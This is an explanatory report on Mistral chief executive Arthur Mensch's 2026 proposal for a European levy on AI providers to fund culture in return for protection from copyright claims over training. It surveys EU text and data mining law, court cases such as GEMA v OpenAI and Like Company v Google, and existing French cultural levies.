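# Arthur Mensch's proposal for a European levy on AI companies to fund culture

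## What EU law says about training AI on copyrighted work

Arthur Mensch is the chief executive of Mistral, a French company that builds large AI models. On 20 March 2026, he proposed in the Financial Times that every company selling AI models in Europe pay a share of its revenue into a fund for European culture, and that the law in return protect those companies from copyright claims over training on material accessible online. How much they would benefit from this protection depends on what the law already allows. The EU has a rule on such training, but it predates the current generation of AI, and the EU's highest court has not yet decided how far it extends.

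### Why training involves copying

Copyright lets the owner of a work forbid others to copy it. Under a 2001 EU directive, this reproduction right covers temporary and permanent copies, in any form, of all or part of a work. Authors hold this right, and performers, producers and press publishers hold similar rights in what they contribute. All of them are called "rightholders".

Copyright holders' right to control copying becomes relevant early in training a language model. A crawler, a program that visits websites automatically, downloads their pages. The developer gathers the pages into a dataset, removes duplicates and converts the text into a uniform format. During training, computers load the dataset piece by piece and adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Verfassungsblog (2025) describes much the same sequence of copying, formatting and processing.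 Mogens Jensen, a Danish member of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (a body separate from the EU), points out in *Copyright enforcement in the artificial intelligence environment* (2026) that sometimes one organisation builds the dataset and another downloads it, which makes further copies.

Lawyers disagree more about the training run and the finished model than about the downloads. Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, an article that Google funded, argues that training as such is not reproduction, because the model encodes statistical patterns and does not fix anyone's protected expression. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) says that training may well involve reproduction. Maciej Szpunar (2026) takes the same view in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, the most authoritative European text on the matter so far.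 An Advocate General advises the EU Court of Justice before the judges decide a case.

### The two mining exceptions

Copying without permission infringes copyright unless an exception covers it. No exception in EU law explicitly mentions AI training, as IPKat's *CJEU receives first referral on chatbots and copyright* (2025) stresses. Developers rely on the text and data mining exceptions in the 2019 Copyright Directive. The directive defines mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations.

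Article 3 allows universities, other research organisations and cultural heritage institutions such as libraries and museums to copy works to which they have lawful access, so that they can mine them for scientific research. Rightholders cannot opt out.

Article 4 is the general exception, and the one a commercial provider needs. It lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works to mine them, for any purpose, and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. The exception does not apply if the rightholder has opted out by expressly reserving the use "in an appropriate manner", which for material on the open web means something like a machine-readable notice. Neither article entitles the rightholder to payment.

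Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has insisted that the 2019 rule in Article 4 covers models that write articles and songs, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also suggests this, since it obliges developers to respect Article 4 reservations, which would make little sense if Article 4 had nothing to do with training. Jensen is unconvinced, and proposes in his report that Council of Europe member states declare the mining exceptions inapplicable to AI training, partly because every EU copyright exception must also pass a general limit known as the three-step test.

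### How the opt-out works, and where it fails

The usual tool is robots.txt, a text file in which site owners list the crawlers they do not want. Szpunar accepts it as a valid reservation. According to Cornelißen (2026) in *EuGH-Gutachten*, he also accepts Google-Extended, a label that site owners can add to that file to keep their pages out of Google's AI training. He thinks a sentence in a site's terms of use might also be enough, if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

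A German appeal court has been stricter about what counts as machine-readable. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that publishes image datasets, for downloading one of his pictures from a stock-photo site whose terms forbade automated copying. The first court suggested that ordinary prose could count as machine-readable if technology existed to detect it. The Higher Regional Court disagreed and required a reservation that machines can interpret. Mondaq's *Text and data mining for AI training* recounts that Kneschke had not shown that the site's wording met that standard in 2021. Combined with Szpunar's view, this ruling means that the same wording could bind a crawler in 2026 even if it had no effect in 2021.

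A site's robots.txt file doesn't cover copies of its work on other sites. Suppose a news site disallows every AI crawler it knows of in its robots.txt file, but one of its articles also appears on another site, perhaps an aggregator that licensed it or a forum where a reader pasted it. If that site has reserved nothing, a crawler can check its robots.txt file, find no objection and download the article.

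It is unclear whether the developer has broken the law. The news site can argue that Article 4 ties the reservation to the work and its rightholder, so it also covers copies of the article on other sites. The developer can reply that a reservation has to be machine-readable, and that the page it copied had none. If a reader pasted the text without permission, the two will also argue about whether the copy was "lawfully accessible". Szpunar rules out manifestly illegal sources such as piracy sites and shadow libraries (large unauthorised collections of books and papers), but an ordinary forum is not obviously one of those. Jensen complains that the directive gives no clear guidance on lawful access or on how to make a reservation.

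Both sides have a practical problem, whoever has the better legal argument. The news site cannot put a file on someone else's server, and it will probably never learn that the crawler visited. The developer has billions of pages to process and cannot tell from the page who owns the text or what the owner wants.

Both rightholders and AI developers have complaints about the opt-out. Rightholders object that the burden falls on them, that they must act again for each new crawler, and that they get no payment if they fail to do so. *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the Commission by Creative Commons, a non-profit that publishes free copyright licences, lists as problems the lack of an agreed standard and developers' disregard for robots.txt. It also concedes that developers find it hard to establish who owns what and to comply with existing reservations. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026),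 a Meta-funded research brief, defends the opt-out as a compromise but says it will succeed only if reservations are standardised and the criteria for their validity are clear.

Cornelißen reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to honour a common robots.txt signal against AI training. That should spare publishers from tracking those companies' crawlers one by one. The signal doesn't cover copies of a work on other sites, because it applies to a location rather than to the work itself. Creative Commons proposes an EU registry of opt-outs, which might help more if developers could match the entries against the text they collect.

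A publisher that refuses to let AI companies use its articles can also lose readers. Chatbots increasingly fetch articles live to answer questions, and Google uses the same crawlers for this as for its search engine. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, the competition scholar Schrepel (2026) points out that Szpunar admits blocking those crawlers may affect how a site appears in search results. Yet Szpunar concludes elsewhere that publishers hold a strong bargaining position, since chatbots need their articles. Schrepel's objection seems right, at least for Google, because a chatbot can replace one newspaper with another, while the newspaper may lose most of its visitors. The problem is smaller for training alone, which publishers can refuse separately through Google-Extended.

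### What the AI Act adds

Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has imposed two copyright duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform many tasks. A provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting Article 4 reservations. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training, using the Commission's template.

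The summary is meant to help rightholders enforce their rights, but publishers doubt that it can. Jensen reports that News Media Europe, a trade association, called the template "alarmingly superficial" and asked for a list of every scraped domain instead of a selection. Even with a full list, the news site in the example could not tell whether its article was among the pages that a crawler took from the third site. Neither duty requires a provider to pay anyone.

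Both duties bind any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Copyright, however, is territorial, so a court would normally judge copying on a server in Virginia by American law, and Article 4 would not apply. The AI Act's preamble addresses this gap by stating that providers should respect EU copyright rules wherever training takes place, so that none gains an advantage from laxer standards elsewhere. But a preamble only guides how a law is interpreted and creates no duty of its own. The safest reading is that a foreign-trained model sold in Europe needs the policy and the summary, but it remains open whether the policy must cover copying that happened entirely abroad. Even if it must, enforcement would fall to the Commission as regulator, and a breach would not by itself give a newspaper a copyright claim over copies made in Virginia.

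### Like Company v Google

The EU Court of Justice has one case on generative AI before it. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of web portals, sued Google over its chatbot, Gemini, and a Budapest court referred four questions to the Court in April 2025. Two concern whether training is reproduction and, if so, whether Article 4 permits it. The other two concern the chatbot's answers. Like Company relies on the press publishers' right, a related right in the online use of press publications, and claims no copyright in the articles themselves.

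The publisher's main evidence concerns a 2023 article on one of its sites, which reported that a Hungarian singer wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Asked for a summary, Gemini described a special pool, including its dimensions, and public criticism of the plan. None of this was in the article, according to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026).

Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. He advises the judges not to answer the training questions, because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles and because training is in any case not an "online use" of a press publication. For completeness, he adds that the mining exception generally permits training on protected works, but he warns that his view on such hypothetical points is sometimes provisional.

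Szpunar is less favourable to Google on chatbot answers than on training. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a chatbot that retrieves an article may infringe the publisher's right if it accessed the article unlawfully, for example by bypassing a paywall, or if its answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts. Szpunar doubts that the dolphin summary meets his test. The headline of Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) fits this half of the opinion but not the half on training.

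The opinion does not bind the Court. The case was still under deliberation in late November 2026, with no date for a judgment. If the judges follow Szpunar on admissibility, they will leave the legality of training undecided.

### The Munich cases

German judges have already gone further, in two cases that GEMA brought before the Munich Regional Court. GEMA is a collecting society, which means it licenses music on behalf of songwriters and publishers and shares out the money among them.

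On 11 November 2025, the court in GEMA v OpenAI ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright in the lyrics of nine German songs, which its models could repeat when users asked for them. It held that the lyrics remained in the models through memorisation, that this was a reproduction, and that the mining exception did not cover it. The ruling was under appeal in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

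GEMA v Suno concerned an American service that generates songs from text prompts. GEMA sued over six hits, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", arguing that Suno needed a licence both to train on them and to offer the resulting generator in Germany. On 31 July 2026 the court largely agreed. Simple prompts produced close copies of the songs, which the judges took as proof that the model contained them. *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026) reports that they compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which loses detail but is still a copy. Suno had obtained the recordings by stream-ripping, which means getting round YouTube's download restrictions.

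Suno had trained its model in the United States, so the court applied US copyright law to the training and German law to the service. It rejected Suno's defence of fair use, the flexible American exception for uses that a court considers fair. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* concludes that offshore training is "no safe harbor", but notes that German law allows only collecting societies to bring this kind of claim, so an individual songwriter or a newspaper could not. Suno must stop using the songs without consent, disclose information and pay damages that the court has yet to set. The judgment was not final when CMS, a law firm, summarised it.

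The Munich court and Szpunar agree more than their outcomes suggest. Like the court, he would deny the exception to a developer that circumvents technical protection, as Suno did. The court adds that a model can be an infringing copy when it has memorised a work, and that would apply even to a developer that collected its data properly. On Szpunar's reading, a provider can already train without paying if it respects reservations, avoids pirated sources and sells a model that does not reproduce its training data. The liability shield would matter most to providers that fail one of those conditions or cannot prove that they meet them.

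### Licence, remuneration right, levy and tax

Rightsholders who can forbid training can also sell permission for it. Szpunar observes that a market for training licences exists and that free training would reduce its revenue. He also expects individual licences to be expensive to negotiate and, as Schrepel notes, has remarked that a tariff may be preferable where those costs are high. The law can organise payment in several ways, which people debating Mensch's proposal often fail to distinguish.

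- A licence is permission from the rightholder, on terms that the two sides negotiate. The rightholder can refuse.

- A remuneration right is a legal claim to be paid for a use that the rightholder cannot forbid. The money belongs to the people whose works were used, usually by way of a collecting society.

- A levy is a compulsory payment set by law, in this case a percentage of the revenue that a provider earns from AI models in the EU. The law assigns the proceeds to a purpose, which may be compensation for particular rightholders but need not be: Creative Commons, for instance, asks for a levy to support open information and explicitly rejects a remuneration right.

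- A tax is compulsory too, but it normally goes into the general budget, where governments can spend it on anything. Paying it buys no permission to use a work.

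## European levies for culture and the first plans to extend them to AI

Europe already had two kinds of levy for culture when Mensch made his proposal. Private copying levies on phones and storage media compensate rightholders for copies of existing works, while charges on streaming services help pay for new films and music. In the three years before March 2026, lawyers and campaigners argued over whether either model would suit AI, or whether Europe should rely on licensing instead.

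### How the private copying levy works

Copying an album onto a phone is a reproduction, which normally requires permission. Article 5(2)(b) of the EU's 2001 copyright directive lets member states allow such copies for private, non-commercial use, provided that rightholders receive "fair compensation". This compensation is for the income they lose, for instance when a person copies an album instead of buying it again. Nobody can measure this loss directly. A French government text on Vie publique describes tracking what each citizen does with a phone as both impossible and undesirable. States therefore estimate how much people copy and put a levy on the devices used for copying.

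Manufacturers and importers pay the levy and can recover it through the retail price. Collecting societies then share out the money without monitoring individual users. Thirty-one European countries run such a scheme, according to the *Private Copying Global Study 2026* (2026) by CISAC, an international confederation of collecting societies, and three similar bodies.

In France, a commission of rightholders, device companies and consumer groups sets the tariff. Commission copie privée's *Compte rendu de la séance du 11 décembre 2025* (2025), the minutes of a meeting, explains the method. The commission surveys what people copy, then excludes illegal copies and those that need a licence anyway. It multiplies what remains by a reference value for each type of content to get an amount per gigabyte for an average device, then uses that amount to derive a rate for each band of storage capacity.

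The rate is €14 for a new smartphone with more than 64 gigabytes of storage and €8.40 for a refurbished one, according to Copie France's *Barèmes de rémunération pour copie privée applicables au 1er janvier 2026* (2026). The importer pays the same levy on a cheap phone as on an expensive one with the same storage, because the levy reflects copying rather than price.

Copie France, the society that collects the levy, sends each company a single invoice and passes the money on every month. A quarter goes to cultural projects and the rest to authors, performers, producers and publishers. For example, *Copie privée numérique de la presse* (2025), a guide from CFC, the society that handles press copying, gives the amount received from Copie France in 2024 as €2.82 million. After deductions of about €706,000 for cultural projects and €63,500 for administration, just over €2 million was left for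 publishers.

Copie France collects around €250 million a year, about three quarters of it on smartphones. Its income therefore falls when phone sales fall, even if people copy just as much on their old phones. One French record producers' society lost 11% of its private copying income in 2025, which Creative Industries News' *SCPP collected €85.5m in neighbouring rights in 2025* (2026) attributes mainly to poor smartphone sales.

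Private copying levies raised €1.06 billion worldwide in 2024, according to CISAC, and revenue has fallen in real terms since 2017. CISAC estimates that consumers pay between €1.14 and €3.19 per person a year, depending on how many devices a household buys. The French total is higher, at roughly €3.60 per resident.

Device makers object that levies have spread to products that people seldom use for copying. Their trade association, DIGITALEUROPE, mentions printers and game consoles in *The case for copyright levies reform* (2024). French rightholders nevertheless want to raise the top smartphone rate to €24 and to charge up to €30 on computers, which are currently exempt. The change could bring in another €100 million, according to Rees (2026) in *Smartphones, PC… la taxe Copie privée pourrait augmenter de 100 millions d’euros*. In a parliamentary question, *Grille tarifaire de la redevance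 copie privée*, the French deputy Philippe Latombe complained that a flat charge penalises poorer buyers and suggested a private copying levy for AI's use of content.

### The Padawan ruling

The leading judgment on how far such a levy can reach is *Padawan SL v Sociedad General de Autores y Editores de España (SGAE)*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2010. SGAE, a Spanish collecting society, had sued Padawan, which sold blank discs and MP3 players, for about €16,800 in unpaid levies. Padawan replied that Spain charged the levy on every disc, including those that businesses bought for their own files.

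The Court held that states must calculate fair compensation from the harm that the private copying exception causes authors. According to the summary of the judgment in JIPLP (2010), a state may presume this harm when a private person buys a device capable of copying, without proof that the buyer copied anything. But the levy must be linked to the presumed use of the device, so states may not charge it to businesses and professionals who clearly buy equipment for purposes other than private copying.

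According to minutes from February 2026 (Commission copie privée, 2026), a more recent ruling refines the test so that it depends on how the buyer uses the device rather than who the buyer is. A professional can show that a device is exempt by certifying that nobody will make private copies on it, provided a national body checks such declarations.

If lawmakers modelled an AI levy on private copying levies, Padawan suggests that they would need a plausible estimate of the harm that training does to rightholders. They would also have to exempt models with no connection to protected works, such as one that a manufacturer trains only on its own sensor data. Revenue is a poor measure of the harm, because a provider can double its sales without copying any more works. But the comparison is limited, because Padawan interprets the words "fair compensation" in the private copying rule, and the mining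 exception in Article 4 doesn't contain them. A levy that funds new work instead of compensating for old work may not have to be based on harm.

### Streaming charges that fund new work

France has levied a charge of this second kind on music streaming since January 2024. French law calls it a tax but earmarks the money for the Centre national de la musique (CNM), a public body that supports the music industry. CNM's *Streaming Tax* gives the rate as 1.2% of a service's revenue above €20 million. Subscription income counts in full, but only 34% of advertising income does. A service that earns €100 million from French subscriptions pays 1.2% of €80 million, or €960,000. Foreign companies pay on the same terms as French ones.

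CNM's *Rapport d’activité 2025* (2026) puts the yield at €10.34 million in 2024 and €17.99 million in 2025. Part of the increase is due to timing, because the first payments did not reach the CNM until March 2024 and a large correction for that year arrived in January 2025. The market also grew, and collection improved. The CNM now sees what each company declares and tells the tax authority what to check more closely. An AI levy would probably need a similar arrangement, because tax inspectors may not know how a provider divides its income between AI models and its other products.

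The money supports projects in recorded music, concerts and publishing, rather than paying people when their songs are streamed. Most of it goes to organisations, but in 2025 the CNM also helped 35 songwriters, composers and comedy writers through a scheme that combines training with a €20,000 grant.

Spotify opposed the levy and had campaigned for a voluntary contribution instead. When the government announced the tax, Spotify withdrew its support from two festivals, the Francofolies de La Rochelle and the Printemps de Bourges (Walfisz, 2023, *Spotify pulls out of French festivals in response to new tax law*). In March 2024 it told French subscribers that the levy would raise their prices. It also complained that the money would "not go directly to artists", according to Complete Music Update (2024). The CNM rejected this, saying that a separate state grant covers its running costs, and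 disputed that the levy alone explained the price rise. Spotify had a point about individual artists, but the levy was not meant to pay them for streams, which licences already cover.

The French state can also keep part of the proceeds. Parliament caps the CNM's income from the streaming levy at €18 million for 2025 and €21 million for 2026, and anything above the cap goes into the general budget. An amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, with a forecast 2026 yield of €21.3 million, proposed a cap of €25 million. The CNM lost more on an older levy on concerts and shows in 2025, when the state kept €11.2 million of the €64.2 million raised.

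France taxes video services to fund its national film centre, the CNC, and free platforms such as YouTube have had a 66% allowance on this tax. The Senate voted on 26 November 2026 to abolish the allowance, as deputies had already done (Choppin, 2026, *PLF 2027 / Sénat : l'abattement sur la taxe YouTube supprimé*). But the deputies had also voted on 4 November to send the extra revenue to the state (Dréant, 2026, *PLF 2027 / Abattement taxe YouTube*). The government then tabled an amendment to take money from the CNC (Satellifacts, 2026, *PLF 2027 : le gouvernement revoit sa copie et souhaite ponctionner le CNC*).

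Since 2018, Article 13 of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive has explicitly allowed EU countries to make video services that target their audiences from another member state help finance European works, if they require the same of their own services. This is an exception to the usual rule that a video service is regulated only by the EU country where it is established, which for Netflix is the Netherlands. Services can contribute by investing in productions or by paying into a national fund. The obligation must be proportionate and non-discriminatory, and it can be based only on what the service earns in the country imposing it. Article 13 covers only audiovisual media services, so France cannot use it to require contributions from an AI provider in Dublin.

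### The French case for licences

The first official French report on how AI companies should pay for culture, submitted to France's advisory council on copyright (CSPLA) on 23 June 2025, recommended neither model. In the legal part of *Task force report on remuneration for cultural content used by AI systems*, Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier (2025) compare ways of organising payment by how much say they leave rightholders. These range from individual negotiation to a compensated exception like the one for private copying, under which rightholders are paid but cannot refuse the use of their work. Joëlle Farchy and Bastien Blain wrote a separate economic part.

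Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier want rightholders to keep the power to refuse the use of their work. They argue that copyright is a form of property, and that the law takes away control over property only for a good reason. The exception for private copying is justified because rightholders would otherwise have to police people's homes, and because the harm is limited. The one for library lending gives the public access to culture. They argue that an exception for AI training would mainly help companies make money, and that European courts might strike it down as disproportionate.

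They add that France could not create such an exception alone, because the list of exceptions in EU law is exhaustive. They cite a March 2025 judgment on the Belgian national orchestra, in which the Court of Justice held that a state could not transfer performers' rights by regulation without their consent, unless an EU exception covered the transfer. They also object that a uniform payment would treat a sought-after work like one that nobody wants, and that a compulsory scheme would stifle a licensing market that is only beginning to form.

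Their alternative is individual licensing, with collecting societies for those who want them. To get AI providers to negotiate, the report proposes a mediator, a duty to disclose evidence in court, and a presumption of use. If there were serious indications that a provider had used a work, a court would assume that it had, unless the provider proved otherwise. French senators later turned this presumption into a bill.

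The legal objection to a purely French exception is strong, but it does not prevent the EU from creating one. The property argument is weaker for works on the open web. Article 4 already lets providers copy them without payment unless the rightholder has opted out, so a remuneration right limited to those works would give their owners something they currently lack. Licensing also works badly for small rightholders. Even according to the report, authorising the use of huge quantities of data can be arduous or impossible, and isolated rightholders would probably not sue because of the cost. Future licences also would not resolve claims over past copying.

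### Academic proposals for a remuneration right

Because of those practical problems, several legal scholars argue that authors should give up the veto in exchange for a guaranteed payment. Christophe Geiger and Vincenzo Iaia proposed a statutory remuneration right for AI training in *The Forgotten Creator* (2024). They worry that a licensing system would leave individual creators with little, since publishers and producers often hold the rights.

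The law professor Nicola Lucchi reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 study for the European Parliament, which the CSPLA report quotes at length. He proposes a new EU exception for training generative AI, with a right to equitable remuneration that authors cannot waive, even in a contract with a publisher. Lucchi considers individual licensing unworkable at the scale and speed of AI training, and thinks that even voluntary collective schemes would leave creators with too little bargaining power. He presents the exception as a long-term solution, and in the short term wants the EU to reaffirm that providers need consent.

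Valérie-Laure Benabou, also quoted in the report, favours different solutions for different sectors. Under one of her options, providers could use works without permission but would have to pay through collecting societies, much as broadcasters do under a statutory licence.

The European Copyright Society, a group of academics, based its January 2025 opinion on existing law, namely Article 18 of the 2019 directive, which entitles authors and performers to appropriate and proportionate remuneration when others exploit their works. The society would apply this right to every stage of generative AI, from training to commercial use. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier accept the principle but find it hard to apply. Article 18 leaves out producers and publishers, and it is unclear what share of which income should be paid for a single text in a vast dataset. Software can measure how closely an output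 resembles a given work, but someone must first know that the work was in the training data.

Martin Senftleben avoids that calculation in *Generative AI and Author Remuneration* (2023). He proposes a levy on what AI systems produce, because their output competes with human work and reduces authors' income whether or not their own texts were in the training data. Collecting societies would use the money for social and cultural funds that improve authors' working and living conditions. The levy compensates authors as a group, so nobody needs to trace individual works. Grants might therefore go to struggling authors whose work was never used in training rather than to successful ones whose work was.

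### Open Future's levy for the information ecosystem

A week after the CSPLA received its report, Open Future, a European think tank that campaigns for open access to knowledge, published a paper that moved further away from copyright. *Beyond AI and copyright* (Keller, 2025) treats generative AI as a technology that changes how a society produces and finds information. One danger Keller identifies is that a few companies will gain control over access to knowledge, which payments to individual creators would do little to prevent.

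Paul Keller proposes a levy on commercial AI services to fund public institutions and those who produce and look after information. In Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons*, he argues for charging for the deployment of AI rather than its training, because copyright law covers only part of what models learn from. A payment tied to copyright would mostly reach professional creators and commercial rightholders. Volunteers who write encyclopaedia articles under a free licence and libraries that digitise old newspapers also contribute to models, but they would have little to claim under copyright.

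Keller's plan also applies to services sold in Europe, so companies could not avoid the charge by training their models elsewhere, as they could with a charge on training. A weakness of the plan is that it gives rightholders no personal claim to compensation for the use of their work in training. In November 2026, Open Future published a detailed mechanism that is closer to copyright and reserves the larger share of the money for creators and rightholders.

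Keller criticized another plan from the same summer more strongly. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, suggested in a draft report that providers pay an interim flat fee of 5–7% of their global revenue. Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* objects that the draft did not specify whose revenue would count, or from which activity. A company like Google sells AI models but earns far more from advertising, so its fee could be enormously larger if all its revenue counted.

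### Paying for past work or funding new work

Any AI levy has to divide its proceeds between people whose works AI providers have already used and people who will make new works. The French private copying levy supports both, with three quarters going to rightholders and one quarter to cultural projects.

If the money is compensation, someone must determine whose works were used. Private copying schemes estimate this from surveys and averages, but nobody can survey AI crawlers, and providers publish only summaries of their training data. Compensation would also be hard to confine to Europeans. Models are trained on a great deal of American text, so a scheme that paid strictly according to use would probably send much of a European levy to the United States. A fund for new work can choose its beneficiaries more freely, as the CNM does when it supports French music.

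A fund is easier to run, but it is also easier for a government to take money from. The chair of France's private copying commission insists that its levy is not a tax and that even the state cannot take over the tariff. Finance ministers have noticed that the CNM and the film centre have no such protection.

A private copying levy accompanies a legal exception that makes the copying it pays for lawful, whereas the 1.2% streaming levy gives Spotify no rights, and the company still needs a licence for every song. Mensch's proposal combines the cultural fund of the streaming model with the legal protection of the private copying model. Rightholders would lose the power to object to training, as they do with private copying, but would not get the individual claim to payment that private copying gives them.

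## What Mensch proposed in March 2026

Mensch presented the levy mainly as a way to help European AI companies compete. In the Financial Times, he argued that American and Chinese companies train their models under looser copyright rules, that European companies face a patchwork of laws, and that the opt-out fails to protect creators. He concluded that, since the current rules satisfy nobody, providers should pay into a cultural fund in exchange for legal certainty.

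### Do foreign companies really have it easier?

Mensch wrote that developers in the United States and China work under "permissive or non-existent copyright rules", according to Tech.eu's *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe*. American rules can still be expensive. In September 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors, according to an AFP report in Columbia Gorge News. That is about €1.3 billion, more than Mistral's revenue target for 2026. But a settlement doesn't decide any legal question, so it doesn't show that American courts would forbid training on copyrighted work. China does have a copyright law, so Mensch's complaint is better understood as being about how little Chinese developers respect it.

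His point is stronger when it is about where the copying happens. On 12 May 2026, Mensch told French deputies investigating the country's digital dependence, under oath, that Mistral trains its new generation of models in France (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). French copyright law therefore applies to the copies Mistral makes there, but normally not to those an American rival makes in the United States.

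EU law does bind foreign providers in other ways. The AI Act's copyright duties apply to them, and the Munich court later applied German law to Suno's service. But it is unclear whether the Act's duties cover training done abroad. Days before Mensch's article, the European Parliament called for EU copyright law to apply to every generative AI system on the EU market, wherever it was trained, according to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*. That call suggests the law does not clearly do this already. Mensch is therefore largely right about training, but foreign companies have less of an advantage once they offer a product in Europe.

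His complaint about fragmentation is also partly right. He told the deputies that data protection law, copyright law and the AI Act all cover data on the internet but have slightly different rules, and that each of the 27 member states has its own enforcement body. Mistral has five people working on compliance. Mensch called this manageable for a company with 1,000 staff, but said it would frighten someone who wanted to start a company.

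The levy would remove only part of that burden. Data protection law and the AI Act would still apply, and providers would have to declare their revenue to another authority. A levy based on a percentage of revenue is easier on small companies than a fixed cost, because it grows with their sales.

An opinion piece on the website of MLGTS, a Portuguese law firm, supports Mensch's view that legal uncertainty weighs most on companies that try to comply. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, points out that smaller competitors cannot match what tech giants spend on lawyers. But French senators warn in a bill that a race to the bottom on copyright could strengthen the American giants at the expense of European AI companies. Mensch's shield would protect Google and OpenAI as fully as Mistral, so it could remove a disadvantage Mistral has in training but would not give it an advantage.

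### Does the failure of the opt-out justify a levy?

Mensch described the legal protection of works online as "patchy, inconsistently applied and overly complex", ITPro reports. His description fits the problem of copies on other sites, but AI companies are partly responsible for these failings. According to a report for the Assemblée nationale, their secrecy about training data is to blame, because rightholders cannot tell whether a provider used their works. Mensch's levy would not end this secrecy, and it would give providers even less reason to disclose what they copied, since nobody's payment would depend on it.

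A broken opt-out could also be a reason to repair it or to expand licensing. Licensing has made little progress. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* cites a 2025 EU Council questionnaire that found collecting societies rarely license works for AI training. Voluntary schemes cover only rightholders who know about them and choose to join, and small creators often lack the time. A developer that buys such a licence therefore gets an incomplete catalogue and still risks claims from rightholders outside it. Open Future, which took up Mistral's idea in November 2026, adds that individual deals are mostly between the largest developers and the largest rightholders.

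These are good reasons for some blanket arrangement covering the open web, but not for choosing a cultural fund over paying the people whose work providers used. A remuneration right managed by collecting societies could cover the same material.

### Who would pay, and on what revenue

Mistral AI sets out the terms in a policy playbook, in nearly the same words as the article. The levy would apply to all commercial providers that place AI models on the market or put them into service in Europe, including Mistral. ITPro's subheading, "Foreign AI firms should pay for European content", is therefore misleading. Mensch stressed that providers based abroad would pay on equal terms because the levy would otherwise put European companies at a disadvantage.

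The playbook mentions no minimum size either. France's streaming levy exempts the first €20 million of a service's revenue, but a start-up would apparently owe Mensch's levy from its first sale. A provider that trained only on licensed books and public-domain works would also pay the same rate as one that trained on every page its crawler could copy. Mistral says the levy reflects providers' "use of content publicly available online", but the amount would depend on their sales.

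It is less clear which sales would count. Mistral charges developers for each token, a fragment of text or other data that a model processes. Mensch gave the deputies the example of a model that costs €1 per million input tokens and €3 per million output tokens. These fees are plainly revenue from an AI model. But Mistral also licenses software that customers run on their own machines, helps them build applications, and charges for storage. If a carmaker buys a model together with six months of engineers' time, someone has to decide how much of the bill is for the model.

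The levy could also be charged twice. Suppose a software company pays Mistral €1 million for access to a model, builds a legal assistant on it and sells €5 million of subscriptions. If only Mistral counts as the provider, the levy applies to €1 million. If the software company also counts because it puts the model into service, the levy applies to €6 million, although only Mistral trained a model.

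### Where the money would go

The proceeds would go to a central European fund that invests in new content and supports Europe's cultural sectors. ITdaily's *Mistral advocates for ‘content tax’ on AI companies* instead describes a payment that compensates authors for the use of their work. Under Mistral's published terms, a novelist could apply to the fund for help with a new book, but she would not be owed money if a provider trained on her earlier work. ITPro correctly notes that the scheme doesn't pay individual creators for their work, and that most of them consider such payment crucial.

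Torregano (2026), in *Mistral Proposes a Fund for Culture*, compares the idea to an innovation fund that Google proposed in 2013 under pressure from rightholders, which he calls primarily a defensive move. The motives are similar, since Mistral also faced accusations at the time. But Mensch wanted a levy on every provider in the market, and he asked for much more in return.

### The rate

Audrey Herblin-Stoop, Mistral's head of external affairs, told AFP that the company was suggesting a levy of 1 to 1.5% of revenue, according to Columbia Gorge News. A provider with €100 million in annual revenue from AI models in Europe would pay €1 million to €1.5 million a year.

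Tech.eu mentions a report of a 1 to 5% levy, which Mistral did not confirm, and Torregano gives 3 to 5%. Mensch's article seems to have named no percentage, and neither does the playbook. Herblin-Stoop's range is the best evidence of what Mistral had in mind, because it comes from a named executive speaking for the company. It is close to the 1.2% that France charges music streaming services and far below the 5–7% of global revenue that Axel Voss suggested in 2025.

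### What the liability shield would cover

According to the playbook, the law would shield providers from liability for training on "materials accessible on the web". The exception in Article 4 probably permits much of this training already, so the shield would matter most for training that the exception doesn't cover.

For example, a provider that trains on articles from a newspaper that has reserved its rights infringes copyright today. The playbook doesn't specify whether such opt-outs would still apply, but the deal would make little sense if they did, because providers would be paying for permission that they mostly have for free and would still face claims whenever they missed a reservation. Since Mensch considers the opt-out unworkable, he presumably meant the shield to override it, at least for material on the open web.

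It is harder to tell whether the shield would cover training on pirated copies. Article 4 requires lawful access, but the word "lawfully" appears neither in the playbook's description of the shield nor in the passages that Tech.eu quotes from the article. An unauthorised copy of a novel on an open website is accessible on the web, so the shield, read literally, would cover a provider that trained on it, even though the mining exception might not. Mistral may not have intended to protect the use of piracy sites, but a law with this wording would give providers grounds to argue that they were protected. The wording is also unclear about articles behind a paywall, which are online but accessible only to subscribers.

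The shield covers training, so rightholders could presumably still sue over a chatbot's answers. It is less clear whether the shield covers a model that has memorised a work, as OpenAI's models had memorised the song lyrics in the GEMA case. OpenAI could argue that it does, because memorisation results from training. GEMA could reply that selling a model that contains the lyrics is a separate act. If a court agreed with GEMA, a provider could pay the levy every year and still lose a case like this one, so the levy would not provide the legal certainty that Mensch promised.

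### What rightholders could still license

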